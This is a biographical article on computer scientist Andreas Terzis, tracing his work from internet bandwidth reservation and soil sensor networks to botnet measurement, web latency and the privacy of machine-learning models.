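# Andreas Terzis: from computer networks to the privacy and security of AI models

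## Career in outline and the UCLA doctorate on sharing internet bandwidth

Andreas Terzis is a computer scientist who has worked on computer networks, low-power sensors, and the privacy and security of machine learning. He received his doctorate in 2000 from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where he studied how separately run networks could share bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry per second. At Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, where he became an associate professor, he built sensor networks, including one that monitored soil. He then moved to Google, where he worked first on faster web transfers and later on machine-learning models that do not expose people's data.

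Terzis received his doctorate in 2000, according to the catalogue record of his dissertation, *A two-tier resource allocation framework for the Internet* (2000). The record names no supervisor, but the Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry *Lixia Zhang* lists him among the doctoral students of Zhang, a UCLA professor and one of the designers of the internet's reservation protocol. His own web page, *Andreas Terzis*, gives his rank at Johns Hopkins and the name of the group he headed there, the Hopkins InterNetworking Research Group, but no dates. *Requirements for OPES Callout Protocols* (Beck, Hofmann and colleagues, 2002) lists Terzis, one of its five authors, as an "Individual Consultant" in December 2002. The final version, *Requirements for Open Pluggable Edge Services (OPES) Callout Protocols* (2004), gives his affiliation in August 2004 as Johns Hopkins, so he probably joined the university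 between those two dates. No reliable source gives his first degree or the exact dates he joined and left Johns Hopkins.

Terzis shares his name with a physicist, whose CV from the University of Patras (2021) in Greece lists a first degree in 1985 and a doctorate in 1991, both in physics and both from Patras. Some citation sites merge the two men. The Rankless profile *Andreas Terzis*, for example, credits a single scholar with 46 papers in atomic and molecular physics and 19 in computer networks, so its totals are wrong for both.

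### Packets, loss and reservations

The internet carries data in packets, small units that travel separately, each with the address of its destination. Machines called routers read the address and pass the packet on. When packets arrive faster than the outgoing link can carry them, the router queues them, and when the queue is full it discards some. This is a common cause of packet loss. A sender can resend the missing part of a file, but in a telephone call a resent packet may arrive too late to be useful.

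Engineers can protect a call by reserving network capacity for it. This works only if the protected traffic stays within the reserved amount, so a router at the network's entrance has to police the traffic by dropping or downgrading packets that exceed the limit. A single operator can manage this within its own network. But a call between two continents crosses several networks whose owners have no authority over one another, and one congested link anywhere along the way can spoil the call.

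One answer in the 1990s was to reserve capacity separately for each stream of packets, or flow. Zhang conceived the Resource Reservation Protocol, RSVP, with colleagues at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center and the University of Southern California. In RSVP, a "path" message travels from the sender to the receiver and records the route in each router. The receiver replies with a reservation message, which goes back along the same route and reserves capacity at each step. The route records and reservations expire unless the machines keep refreshing them, so a crashed computer does not hold capacity indefinitely. Zhang moved to UCLA in 1995, as she recounts in *Lixia Zhang's Bio*, and much of Terzis's early work involved RSVP.

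According to the Information Sciences Institute's project page, *ReSerVation Protocol 2 (RSVPTNT)*, last modified in July 1998, Zhang and Terzis designed and implemented RSVP's diagnostic facility. Terzis, Braden and colleagues (2000) explain in *RSVP Diagnostic Messages* why it was needed. If a reservation failed, the user's computer received an error message from the point of failure but no information about the routers before or after it. If the reservation succeeded, the computer received no details, not even whether a router had merged its request with someone else's.

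A diagnostic request starts at the receiver's end of the route, or at a router partway along, and moves towards the sender. Every router that runs RSVP attaches a report on the reservation, including its refresh timer and whether it has been merged, and counts the routers without RSVP that the request has crossed since the last report. At the far end, the request becomes a reply and returns to the requester. If the request grows too large on the way, a router sends the reports collected so far back to the requester and forwards the request without them. The procedure does not alter reservations or check whether a route has spare capacity. The authors ruled out a capacity check because it would have meant changing how routers admit new traffic.

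Terzis worked on other parts of RSVP too. The dblp bibliography *Andreas Terzis* lists 1999 papers with Zhang and others on how the protocol refreshes its records and on reservations for mobile computers. It also lists a standards document from 2000 on carrying reservations through tunnels, where one packet travels inside another.

If neighbouring networks made a separate agreement for every flow, such as a call or video stream, the records at their borders would grow in proportion to the number of flows, and the agreements would change whenever a call began or ended. Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, therefore developed a lighter scheme called Differentiated Services. Each packet carries a mark that assigns it to a class, and routers in the middle of a network read only the mark. Routers at the edges, where there is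 less traffic, do the careful sorting and policing. By the late 1990s the marks and their treatment were well on the way to becoming standards. Terzis took up the question of how much capacity each class should get at each router and how separately owned networks should agree on it, which nobody had settled.

### The two-tier model

The fullest openly available account of his answer is *A Two-Tier Resource Management Model for the Internet*, a 1999 conference paper by Terzis, Lan Wang, J. Ogawa and Zhang. They borrowed their plan from how the internet already finds routes. A university pays one provider to deliver all its traffic, wherever it is going. The provider makes its own arrangements with neighboring networks, which do the same with their neighbors. Nobody negotiates with every network on the path, and each operator can run its own network as it likes.

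The paper treats capacity in the same way. Inside its own network (the first tier), an operator may use any method, even a separate reservation for each flow. Neighbouring operators (the second tier) agree only on a limit for the combined traffic of each class that crosses their border, and this limit should seldom change. An end-to-end guarantee is then a chain of these agreements.

A "bandwidth broker", a logical role that one or several computers can fill, manages the limits. The authors credit the idea to Nichols, Jacobson and Zhang (1997), in *A Two-bit Differentiated Services Architecture for the Internet*. Each network has a broker, which oversees capacity inside the network and negotiates with the brokers of neighboring networks. The router where traffic leaves the first network shapes it, holding packets back so that the stream stays within the limit. The router where the traffic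 enters the second network polices it, checking that it is within the limit.

Suppose network A sends traffic to network B under a limit of 10 Mbit/s (million bits per second). When traffic passes 80% of the limit, or 8 Mbit/s, the broker requests a higher limit of 1.5 times the measured traffic. These figures are illustrative; the paper states the rule in symbols. Traffic has now reached 8.5 Mbit/s, which is enough to trigger a request.

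1. A's exit router reports the 8.5 Mbit/s to A's broker, together with the address of B's entry router.
2. A's broker asks B's broker for 1.5 × 8.5 = 12.75 Mbit/s.
3. B's broker asks B's entry router whether the network has room inside for the increase.
4. The entry router checks. If there is room, it raises its policing limit to 12.75 Mbit/s and replies yes.
5. B's broker accepts A's request.
6. A's broker tells A's exit router to raise its shaping limit to 12.75 Mbit/s.

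B's policing limit goes up before A releases any extra traffic, so B does not drop packets it has just agreed to carry.

If *h* is the fraction of the limit that triggers a request and *k* is the multiplier, *h* × *k* must be greater than 1, or a request might be for less than the network already has. With a trigger of 80% and a multiplier of only 1.2, traffic of 8.1 Mbit/s would produce a request for 9.72 Mbit/s, below the existing limit of 10 Mbit/s. In the main example the product is 1.2, and the next request goes out at 10.2 Mbit/s, after traffic has grown by a further 20%. A lower trigger leaves more room for sudden bursts and slow negotiations. It can also stop one change from setting off another in every network down the chain, since a neighbour with spare room need not request more. However, it also means paying for more capacity that goes unused.

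Reductions are deliberately slower. When traffic falls well below the limit, the exit router notifies its broker, which counts down from a preset number and acts only when the count reaches zero. The broker then cuts the limit by a fixed proportion, whatever the current traffic. If the new limit depended on current traffic, a sharp dip followed by a recovery would force two renegotiations. The traffic estimate is also slower to fall than to rise. It rises as soon as one short sample exceeds it, but falls only at the end of a longer window, to the highest sample in that window.

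### Where the traffic goes

Step 4 contains the hardest part of the design. A has sent B the amount of traffic to expect but not its destinations. B has to determine those itself, because spare capacity on its northern links can't be used for packets heading south.

In the proposed design, each entry router counts the bytes of favoured traffic for every destination it knows. It finds the exit for each destination in the tables of the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to exchange information about the addresses they can reach, and adds up a total for each exit. It then uses RSVP to reserve capacity across the network to each exit, with one reservation for the whole stream instead of possibly thousands. When A requests more capacity, B's entry router divides the increase among the exits on the assumption that new traffic will split as the existing traffic does. In the example, A requests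 an extra 2.75 Mbit/s. If 60% of A's traffic now leaves B by one exit and 40% by another, the router tries to reserve an extra 1.65 Mbit/s to the first and 1.10 Mbit/s to the second. If either attempt fails, B refuses the whole request.

Terzis and colleagues admit that this heuristic can fail. One large new video feed to an unusual destination would be enough to make it fail. An accepted request is therefore a forecast, and the "guarantee" is weaker than the exchange between brokers suggests.

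B also arranges capacity with the networks beyond it only after agreeing to carry A's traffic, so B may accept the traffic and then be refused capacity further on. It is hard to know which sources to warn, because none of them requested capacity to a particular place. The paper proposes tracing the traffic back from the blocked exit. B's broker checks which of its border routers are sending traffic towards that exit, and how much. It then chooses which neighbours must cut back, partly according to their contracts. A customer who has accepted refunds for lost traffic must cut back before one who paid for delivery at all times. The warning passes from broker to broker until it reaches the networks where the traffic starts. They can end some flows, slow the whole stream or downgrade part of it to ordinary service.

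The authors acknowledge other unsolved problems. The number of reservations inside a transit network, one that carries traffic between other networks, can grow with the square of the number of its border routers, so twenty routers could need 380 reservations. They call this an early solution and were already looking for one without that growth. Running a broker on several machines protects against a crash, but the machines must then keep their records consistent. Because reservations cost money, brokers also need to authenticate their messages, and in a large network they would need a secure way to find one another.

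### Simulation and adoption

The team tested the design in simulation, using a program that grew out of their earlier RSVP simulator and modelled senders, border routers, interior routers and brokers. One set of runs examined whether information about capacity could spread through many networks without a message for each flow. The other examined the service that applications received, to compare the design with existing ones. The team concluded that the two-tier model can give applications effective service from end to end, but called the results preliminary and a proof of concept. That seems right, because a simulation can show that the messages and limits work together under the traffic its designers chose, but not whether competing companies would let software commit them to paying for capacity. The team expected the first agreements to be fixed or rarely changed, with automatic adjustment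 coming later as operators gained experience.

The proposal did not become an internet standard. Terzis and four co-authors submitted it to the IETF in November 1998 as a draft, *A Two-Tier Resource Management Model for Differentiated Services Networks* (Zhang, Yavatkar and colleagues, 1998). The draft expired and never entered the series of published standards documents, though the RSVP diagnostic facility did in January 2000. Other researchers took up the broker idea. *Design of a Multi-layer Bandwidth Broker Architecture*, by Politis, Sampatakos and Venieris of the National Technical University of Athens, proposed a version and described brokers as the focus of the internet community's efforts on service quality. This shows interest among researchers, but there is no comparable evidence that commercial networks ever used such brokers to negotiate with one another.

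Terzis kept publishing with Zhang until 2009. By then their joint work had moved from bandwidth to the domain name system, which translates names into internet addresses, and to what happens when operators misconfigure it.

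## Johns Hopkins: sensor networks and measuring internet threats

At Johns Hopkins, Terzis moved from large networks with plenty of power to small, low-power wireless sensor networks. In these networks, small devices called motes, usually battery-powered, take measurements and pass them on by radio. Each mote has a simple processor, some memory, a few sensors and a weak radio. Much of the work of his Hopkins InterNetworking Research Group was on sensor networks, which the group wanted to make reliable enough for scientists in other fields to run themselves.

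The US National Science Foundation supported this aim by giving Terzis a CAREER award, a grant for early-career researchers (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, *Project Genome*). The grant's number was CNS-0546648 (Szlavecz, Terzis and colleagues, 2006, *Life Under Your Feet*). According to the grants database Grantome, the project was to produce software that would predict packet loss at a site and work out where to put extra relays. The project's closing report describes ways of placing motes that gave good radio links two to three times longer than a naive layout did.

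### Why soil ecologists wanted more measurements

The group's longest project, called Life Under Your Feet, put sensors in soil. Terzis worked on it with Katalin Szlavecz, a soil ecologist, and Alex Szalay, a physicist, both at Johns Hopkins. Jim Gray, a database researcher at Microsoft, helped start it.

Soil animals live in clusters, and ecologists often can't tell why. One patch of ground may be full of earthworms and the next nearly empty, perhaps because the first is slightly wetter. Ecologists usually sent a technician once a week, month or season to take a few readings, which they then averaged. The averages hid the differences they wanted to study, and the visits disturbed the habitat. Szlavecz and her co-authors estimated that observing earthworm clusters would take a grid of at least 50 points, 5 to 10 metres apart. They also wanted readings about every ten minutes during a rainstorm,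 because hourly readings would miss too much.

In September 2005 the team placed ten motes about two metres apart in a wood beside the campus. Each mote measured soil moisture and temperature every minute and saved the readings in its own memory, which could hold 22 days of data. Systems that transmitted each reading once and kept no copy could lose up to half of their readings. Because the motes kept their readings, a base station could download them in bulk, list the missing packets and request each one again.

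The base station stood in an office window about 35 metres away and missed between 66% and 71% of the motes' regular status messages. Repeated transmissions would have drained the batteries, so for most downloads someone walked to the edge of the site with a laptop. Even so, the ten motes produced more than six million readings in 147 days. Among other things, the readings showed that the soil 10 cm down never froze, although the surface fell below 0 °C several times. Some soil invertebrates stay active just above freezing, so this helps zoologists decide when to take samples.

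Szlavecz and colleagues put the cost of each mote at about $1,000, including sensors, case and labour. Calibrating a sensor cost more than buying it. The moisture sensors also responded to temperature, so the team had to test each one at three moisture levels and three temperatures. The team also had to bring motes back to the laboratory because of two software faults. The project had three computer scientists for every ecologist, and its members hoped to eventually need only one for every ten ecologists.

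### Three generations of hardware

*Wireless Sensor Network for in situ Soil Moisture Monitoring* (2021), which Terzis co-wrote with Fang, Hu and colleagues, reviews fifteen years of the project. The first motes, MicaZ devices from Crossbow, cost nearly $200 each without soil sensors. The board that connected the sensors broke easily, and the original moisture sensors soon deteriorated. The team replaced the sensors and then, in 2007, the motes.

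The second-generation mote, the Tmote Sky, was cheaper and had four times the measurement resolution and twice the storage. The team gave it an external antenna for longer range and a lithium battery with about ten times the capacity of the two AA batteries used before. But the connectors and cable for each sensor board cost almost $30, assembly took a lot of manual work, and moisture still got into the cases.

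The cases had done fairly well in a 24-hour underwater test, but they did worse outdoors. The sun heated the air inside, sometimes to 70 °C, and the pressure opened tiny cracks in the seals. When cold rain fell on the case, the pressure dropped and damp air came in through the cracks. After six months to a year, motes stopped working. The team eventually gave up on sealing the motes and put them in acrylic tubes with an open bottom, where the humidity stays the same as outside and water does not build up.

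For the third generation, from 2013, the team designed its own mote, called Bacon, and a sensor board called Toast. A Bacon mote cost $20 to make in large numbers and used about a tenth of the Tmote Sky's power. Its radio ran at 900 MHz instead of 2.4 GHz because the older radios had lost much of their range on wet days, which the team blamed on water vapour. Terzis probably had a smaller part in this generation. Doug Carlson led its software, according to Terzis's own web page on the project, *Life Under Your Feet*, and Terzis's first papers about Google's network also date from 2013.

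### Koala and the lost clocks

In the first deployment, the radio was on for about 22 minutes a day to send status messages, which on average drew about 45 times as much current as taking the measurements. Turning the radio off would save power, but nobody could contact a mote while its radio was off.

*Koala*, a 2008 paper by Terzis and two members of his group, Razvan Musaloiu-E. and Chieh-Jan Mike Liang, proposed a way round this. Musaloiu-E. led the project's software in its first two generations. Under Koala, motes sleep until the base station starts a download, then wake one another. They report which neighbours they can reach, and the base station calculates the routes and sends them out. The motes pass their readings along these routes and go back to sleep. The aim was for motes to be active about 0.1% of the time, or 86 seconds a day. Unlike routers running RSVP, Koala's motes store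 no routes between downloads, so they spend no energy refreshing them.

Koala also let distant motes reach the base station through their neighbours, so most of the trips with a laptop were no longer needed. But a mote with a failing battery could still answer the wake-up call, so the base station would include it in a route, and the mote would then fail to pass on the data. The retries drained the other motes' batteries faster. For the third generation, the team replaced the single route with several motes sending the same packet at exactly the same moment, so that delivery depended less on any one mote.

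The motes also had no reliable clock, and a mote that restarted after a fault could record weeks of readings without any record of when it took them. Jayant Gupchup and others in the group used the motes' light sensors to date the readings. The length of the day gave the approximate date, and the midpoint between dawn and dusk gave local noon. This was accurate to within a few minutes, which was good enough for samples taken every five to ten minutes. Later motes exchanged clock readings with their neighbours, and a few carried GPS receivers, so the team could work out the time of a measurement even if the base station had been unavailable for weeks.

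### Cub Hill

The largest and longest deployment was at Cub Hill, a suburban area 14 km north of central Baltimore. The motes stood mostly in forest and lawns and measured soil temperature and moisture at depths of 10 and 20 cm. At its largest, the network recorded 106 soil moisture values every ten minutes. It collected 100,745,909 samples in all, including 39,471,983 environmental samples, of which 17,627,640 were soil moisture. The remaining 61 million or so presumably recorded the state of the motes, such as battery voltage.

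In June 2010 the team put new batteries in all the motes and left the 50-node network alone for 18 months. Fang and colleagues counted a mote as running until the last day on which it delivered at least 90% of its expected data. By that measure, 90% of the motes ran for more than six months and 77% for more than a year. Elsewhere they give June 2011 as the end of maintenance, but they measure survival from the 2010 battery change. They estimate that two visits a year would keep the yield above 90%.

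Low batteries caused 43% of the failures, software defects 11% and moisture 9%. The remaining 37% had no known cause. The moisture figure is probably too low, because a mote that flooded suddenly in a storm would have stopped before recording any moisture, and its failure would have been counted as unknown. Nobody stole or vandalised a mote, which surprised the team.

The readings supported the ecologists' case for dense measurement. Average monthly moisture was very similar in forest and grass, but moisture differed a great deal between spots under the same kind of cover, which a technician's averages would not have shown. The network also recorded how each spot responded to rain, including the rain from Hurricane Irene in 2011.

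The team also used its motes in an Ecuadorian rainforest, in the Atacama Desert and in studies of how turtles spend the winter. It had less success handing the system over to scientists. In *Wireless Sensor Networks for Soil Science*, written after two Baltimore deployments, Terzis, Musăloiu-E. and colleagues still listed low-level programming, calibration and sensor faults as obstacles. In 2021 Fang and colleagues reported that even the third generation needed regular help from technicians and was too complicated for many soil scientists to adopt.

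### RACNet

In a data centre, motes could draw power from the servers, but there were far more radios in one room. Terzis and Liang built RACNet, a sensor network for data centres, with Jie Liu, Feng Zhao and others at Microsoft. Operators often overcooled their servers because they could not see where the heat was, and they tended to turn the cooling up when a server raised a heat alarm. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2008) reported in *RACNet* that only 30% to 60% of a typical centre's energy went to its computing equipment. They had seen temperatures change by 10 °C in five minutes, so they wanted a reading from each sensor every 30 seconds.

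They first tested the radio conditions with 32 motes spread across a 12,000-square-foot server room. The average mote was in range of 82% of the others, so transmissions would often collide, and the metal racks made reception worse. To cut the number of radios, the team put one radio mote on each rack and wired a chain of cheaper sensors to it.

RACNet also differed from Koala in letting the motes find their own routes, choosing the path that should need the fewest transmissions. Koala's base station needs a map of which motes can reach which, and in a crowded room that map can grow with the square of the number of motes. In RACNet, a gateway requests stored readings from one mote at a time, which prevents collisions. Several gateways can work at once on different radio channels, and motes move between channels to even out the load. A 2009 conference paper by Liang, Liu and colleagues, also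 titled *RACNet*, describes a version in which the motes pass round a token that controls whose turn it is.

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2009), in *Enabling Reliable and High-Fidelity Data Center Sensing*, described RACNet, a network of 694 sensors, 174 of them with radios, in a Microsoft facility. It had run for more than seven months and was collecting over 2.5 million records a day. About 99% of the expected data arrived over one 72-hour period, whereas earlier sensor networks had typically delivered 20% to 60%. The comparison somewhat favours RACNet because it did not have to save power by putting its radios to sleep. In a sample of 10,000 readings, more than 90% arrived within 30 seconds.

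The measurements showed that the middle of a rack was the coolest part, although the cold air came up through the floor. When maintenance staff turned off a cooling unit for 12 minutes, Liu and colleagues recorded the air entering the middle of one rack warming at almost 40 °C an hour, twice the safe rate for one common model of hard drive. They concluded that servers with many drives need careful placement wherever cooling might fail.

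### Tracking botnets

Terzis also published on internet security in these years. He and Fabian Monrose, a colleague at Johns Hopkins, studied botnets, which are groups of infected computers controlled by one operator. Criminals use them to send spam, steal identities and extort money from businesses. In 2006 most operators sent their commands through Internet Relay Chat, a group chat system.

In *A Multifaceted Approach to Understanding the Botnet Phenomenon*, Rajab, Zarfoss, Monrose and Terzis (2006) tracked 192 botnets over more than three months. They first monitored unused internet addresses, where almost any incoming traffic is suspect. To collect the malicious software that arrived, they used programs that imitated vulnerable computers, as well as real copies of Windows XP without security updates. A firewall kept the infected machines from attacking anyone else. The team then ran each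 captured program on an isolated network to learn which chat server it contacted and how it answered commands. With this information, their own software could join the botnet as if it were an infected computer and record the operator's commands.

At least 27% of the connection attempts reaching the unused addresses came from computers known to be spreading botnets. The true share was probably higher, because the team counted only sources that had successfully delivered a botnet program. The team also found that a botnet's size depends on how one counts. Three botnets that it followed closely had infected an average of more than 10,000 computers each, but no more than about 3,000 were online at once. The smaller number matters more for an attack that needs many machines immediately.

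To survey botnets more widely, the team used the domain name system (DNS). A computer usually looks up a server's address through a nearby DNS server, which keeps the answer for a set time in case other computers need it. If a DNS server holds the address of a botnet's chat server, at least one computer that relies on it has probably looked for that botnet. The team found such traces on about 85,000 of the 800,000 DNS servers it checked, or 11%, but each trace could come from one infected computer or from hundreds.

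### Estimating a crowd from DNS records

In *Peeking Through the Cloud* (2008), Moheeb Abu Rajab, Monrose, Terzis and Niels Provos of Google found a way to estimate the number. They were concerned with privacy as well as botnets. Companies that ranked websites by popularity relied on browser toolbars that recorded the pages people visited, while DNS records could give a count without identifying anyone.

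The method depends on how soon someone asks for an address again after the stored copy expires. Suppose a DNS server keeps an address for ten minutes. A check at 12:00 shows four minutes left, so the copy dates from 11:54 and will expire at 12:04. A check at 12:10 shows seven minutes left, so the new copy dates from 12:07. Nobody asked for the address between 12:04 and 12:07. These gaps are shorter when there are more users.

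If requests arrive at random, the total request rate is 1 divided by the average gap. Dividing that rate by the rate for a single user gives the number of users. In a test on a small department's network, the team estimated 23 requests an hour for CNN's website. A typical user made 0.78 an hour, which gives about 30 users; the actual number, according to the department's log, was 26. For Google's site, the team estimated 93 users, and the actual number was 104.

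The team then ranked the 100 most popular websites using 495 DNS servers around the world. The ranks differed from those of Alexa, a leading toolbar-based service, by 4.5 places on average. There was no true ranking to check either list against, so this shows only that the two broadly agree. A website owner could cheat by sending requests each time the stored copy expired, but would have to do so on many of the chosen servers. To make this harder, the team proposed picking the servers at random and changing them regularly.

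Botnets were a harder test. The team could count the members of two botnets from chat logs, which gave true sizes of 12,700 and 10,690. The 2006 method found traces of them on only 1,700 and 1,452 DNS servers. The new method estimated 8,400 and 6,350 infected computers, which was much closer but still 34% and 41% too low. The team attributed much of the shortfall to DNS servers it could not check, since about half of those on its original list did not answer such queries properly. The method also requires a figure for how often an infected computer looks up its chat server. The team had that figure, once every 6.4 hours, only because it had already infiltrated 470 botnets.

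## Google: faster web transfers, then private machine learning

Terzis was at Google by August 2013, when Flach, Dukkipati and colleagues (2013) published *Reducing Web Latency*. He is the third of ten authors, six from Google and four from the University of Southern California. The paper returns to packet loss, this time as a cause of slow web pages.

### Recovering lost packets sooner

Web pages usually travel over the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), in which the receiver acknowledges the packets that arrive and the sender resends the missing ones. If packet 3 of 10 is lost, the sender can tell from the replies to packets 4 to 10 and resend it quickly. But no packets follow packet 10, so if that one is lost, the sender has to wait for a timer to run out before resending it.

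Flach and colleagues measured billions of connections between Google's servers and its users. About 10% lost at least one packet, and transfers with a loss took five times as long on average as those without. Servers repaired 77% of the losses only after a timer ran out, because web responses are short and losses tend to come at the end of a burst. The median timer was six times as long as a round trip. Shorter timers would have caused more false alarms, which already made up about 40% of timeouts. Each false alarm makes the sender cut its rate sharply.

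The team tried three remedies, called Reactive, Corrective and Proactive. With Reactive, a sender that has heard nothing for about two round trips sends a probe, either a new packet or a second copy of the last one. The reply shows what is missing, and the sender resends it at once. Only the sender needs new software, and the extra traffic averages 0.5%.

Corrective adds a coded packet to each group, from which the receiver can rebuild any one missing packet without a resend. It adds about 10% to the traffic and needs new software at both ends, so the team tested it only in emulation. There it cut the 99th-percentile latency of short transfers by 29% when losses came in clusters. (The 99th percentile is the time that only the slowest 1% of transfers exceed.)

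Proactive sends every packet twice. Google had enough capacity to do this on the connections between its data centres and the servers it keeps near users, because video dominated the traffic there and urgent web traffic was less than 1% of the total.

All three methods could have harmed other users of the network. A TCP sender treats a loss as a sign of congestion and slows down, but if a spare copy hides the loss, the sender may keep adding to an already full queue. The team therefore designed the sender to slow down even when the extra packets had repaired the loss.

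With Proactive inside Google's network and Reactive on the connections to users, mean latency fell by 23% and 99th-percentile latency by 47%. The slowest transfers gained most because most of the others had lost no packets. A company that did not control both ends of its internal connections could use only Reactive. Google had already used Reactive on hundreds of billions of transfers, while its trial of Proactive lasted a month.

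According to Terzis's list of papers on Google's research site, he also worked on packetdrill (2013), an open-source tool for testing network software that helped its developers add loss probes to Linux and fix 10 bugs. In 2015 he and others proposed CQIC, which estimates a mobile link's capacity from signals the phone and base station already exchange. In early tests, CQIC carried small and medium transfers at 1.08 to 2.89 times TCP's speed.

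### Policing in practice

In Terzis's doctoral design, a network shaped its traffic to a limit agreed with its neighbour, so the neighbour's policing should rarely have dropped packets. An internet provider that polices video usually has no such agreement with the video server, which detects the limit through packet loss.

*An Internet-Wide Analysis of Traffic Policing* (2016), by Terzis, Flach and others, measured how common policing was. The team wrote a program to detect policing in server records and ran it on 270 billion packets sent to 28,400 networks by hundreds of servers at a large online content provider. Depending on the region, up to 7% of the transfers that lost packets showed signs of policing. These transfers had, on average, about six times the loss rate of other transfers, and video playback was worse. The program may have missed policing that dropped few packets, which would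 make the average loss rate look higher than it was. The team recommended that servers space out their packets, or that providers shape the traffic instead of policing it.

### What a model reveals about its training data

Terzis's list has no networking papers after 2016. His machine-learning papers begin around 2022. ML Anthology's *Terzis, Andreas* lists two conference papers from that year, both with Nicholas Carlini, then at Google. Terzis gives no reason for the change on his web page.

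Another 2022 paper by Terzis, Carlini and four others, *Membership Inference Attacks from First Principles*, is about attacks meant to determine whether a particular example was in a model's training data. For example, if a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, anyone who could show that it had used a person's record would know that the person had cancer. The paper introduced a method in which the attacker trains many similar models, some with the example and some without, and records how confidently each one classifies it. The attacker then checks which group the target model's confidence matches more closely.

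Such attacks work best on unusual examples, which models tend to memorise, so an obvious remedy is to delete the most exposed examples and retrain the model. In *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022), Carlini, Papernot and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small labelled images. They trained 200,000 models on random halves of the set, ranked the images by how often the attack succeeded on each, and removed the 5,000 most exposed.

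They set the attack so that it wrongly flagged only 0.01% of the images outside the training data. At that setting, it correctly identified 1.5% of the training images. The removal would have cut this to 0.1% if the other 45,000 images had stayed as safe as before. After retraining, however, the rate was 0.6%, because images that had been fairly safe were now exposed, like the next layer of an onion.

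Carlini and colleagues ruled out several explanations. Chance did not explain the ranking, since the rankings from two separate sets of 100,000 models had 4,974 of the 5,000 images in common. The smaller dataset did not explain the effect either, because removing 5,000 random images left the attack about as successful as before. To test whether the deletions had freed space in the model to memorise other images, they filled the gap with 5,000 odd, randomly labelled images from another dataset, and the effect remained.

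The best explanation is that unusual images hide similar ones. Removing 10 carefully chosen images raised the attack's accuracy on another image from 66% to 81%. An audit that finds someone's data safe may therefore be out of date as soon as other people withdraw theirs. This is a problem for machine unlearning, which tries to remove an example's influence from a trained model. *SoK* (2023), a later survey of memorisation, likewise describes audits as finding the outer layers of the onion. The experiments used small image classifiers, so the figures do not apply directly to language models.

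### Differential privacy and private training

Differential privacy avoids the need to guess which examples are at risk, because it limits the influence of every one. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ by one record. Let *M* be a process with some randomness in it, such as training a model, and let *O* be any set of possible results. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every *O*,

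Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *O*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *O*] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can multiply the probability of any result. Delta (δ) is a small extra allowance, which designers set close to zero. If both are 0, the record makes no difference. If ε is 2, the multiplier can be as high as about 7.4, so a result with a 1% chance without someone's record could have about a 7.4% chance with it. If ε is 8, the multiplier can be almost 3,000, so the privacy guarantee is weak.

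Before Terzis entered the field, other researchers developed the usual method of training a model privately, which changes two steps of ordinary training. For each example in a batch, the computer calculates a gradient, the adjustment to the model that would most quickly reduce its error on that example. It shrinks any gradient larger than a fixed size to that size, which limits the effect of each example. It then adds the gradients together, adds random noise to the total, and uses the result to update the model. The noise makes it hard to tell whether any one example contributed.

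### Proven and measured leakage

Each training step can leak a little information about the training data. The standard privacy proof adds up this leakage as if an attacker had seen the model after every step, but attackers usually see only the finished model. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (Steinke, Nasr and colleagues, 2024) compares the proven limit on leakage with what an attacker can learn from the finished model alone. Terzis is one of its ten authors, who presented it at a conference in 2025.

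In each image experiment, they trained 1,024 models, half with a test example called a canary and half without it. The better an attack can tell the two groups apart, the higher ε must be. An audit therefore gives a minimum for the leakage, while the proof gives a maximum.

They also proposed an estimate that requires no training. It assumes that the canary pushes the model in the same direction by the same amount whenever training selects it. Suppose each of *T* training steps selects each example with probability *q* and adds noise of variance σ². Without the canary, the total push in that direction is noise with variance σ²*T*. Including the canary adds the number of times training selected it, which follows a binomial distribution. The estimated ε measures how well anyone could tell the two totals apart.

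| Model | Batch size | Proven maximum ε | Estimated ε | Measured minimum ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 4,096 | 8 | 6.34 | 1.7 |
| Image classifier | 512 | 12 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Image classifier | 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2 language model | 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 language model | 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 language model | 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

Engineers often train private models in very large batches to keep the proven ε low, which takes a lot of computation. Here, smaller batches raised the proven ε a great deal but hardly changed the other two figures. Some of the extra computation may therefore lower the proven ε more than it improves actual privacy. But the measured figure depends on the attack used, and a better attack might reveal more leakage.

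The estimate can also be too low. Steinke and colleagues built an artificial case in which the finished model kept a trace of every training step, and their attack matched the proven maximum. They consider such a case unlikely in practice, but because it is possible, nobody can prove a limit below that maximum for all models without further assumptions.

### Generating private synthetic text

A company may want to share the patterns in its customers' messages without sharing the messages. Privately training a language model on the messages and having it write new ones takes a lot of computing. In *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation*, Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024) left the model unchanged and protected only the text it produced. Umar Syed proposed the method and Alex Bie ran most of the experiments. Terzis advised the project with Natalia Ponomareva and Sergei Vassilvitskii.

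1. The program divides the private texts into batches of, say, 250, with each text in only one batch.
2. It puts each text in a separate prompt that requests something similar. For each prompt, the model scores every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next.
3. The program limits the scores to a fixed range, so that no text can have too much influence, and averages them across the batch.
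4. It also runs a public prompt that contains no private text. If the public and private predictions are close, according to a comparison with some noise added, it draws the next token from the public prediction. Otherwise it draws one at random according to the averaged scores.
5. It adds the token to every prompt and repeats the process until the text is complete. It then starts another text, and stops using the batch once it has drawn a set number of private tokens.

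Earlier methods of this kind produced fewer than ten examples at a reasonable level of privacy. One reason was that they added noise to protect the model's whole list of probabilities, although they released only one token from it. Amin and colleagues calculated that, at a similar level of privacy, this noise would leave less than a 1% chance of writing 30 tokens without a mistake, even if every next token were obvious. Their own method relies for privacy on the randomness in drawing each token, so it distorts the text much less.

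Using separate batches also greatly reduces the privacy loss. Without the public prompt, drawing *r* private tokens from a batch of *s* texts has a privacy loss of ρ = ½*r*(*c*/(*s*τ))², where *c* sets the range of the scores and the temperature, τ, sets how random the draw is. This gives ε = ρ + √(4ρ ln(1/δ)). With *s* = 250, *c* = 10 and τ = 2, which the team found to work well, drawing 80 tokens gives ρ = 0.016. If δ is one in a million, ε is about 0.96.

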